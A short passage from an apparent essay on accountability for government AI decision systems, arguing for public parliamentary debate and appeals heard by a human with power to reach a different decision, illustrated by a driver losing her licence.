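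A government could meet those obligations without making every calculation understandable. Parliament could publicly debate its reasons for adopting a system and the evidence supporting it, and people could appeal to a human who had to give reasons specific to their case. The human would need the time and power to reach a different decision. If a second AI heard the appeals, the driver could lose her licence and then her appeal without anyone being able to tell her what she had done wrong.
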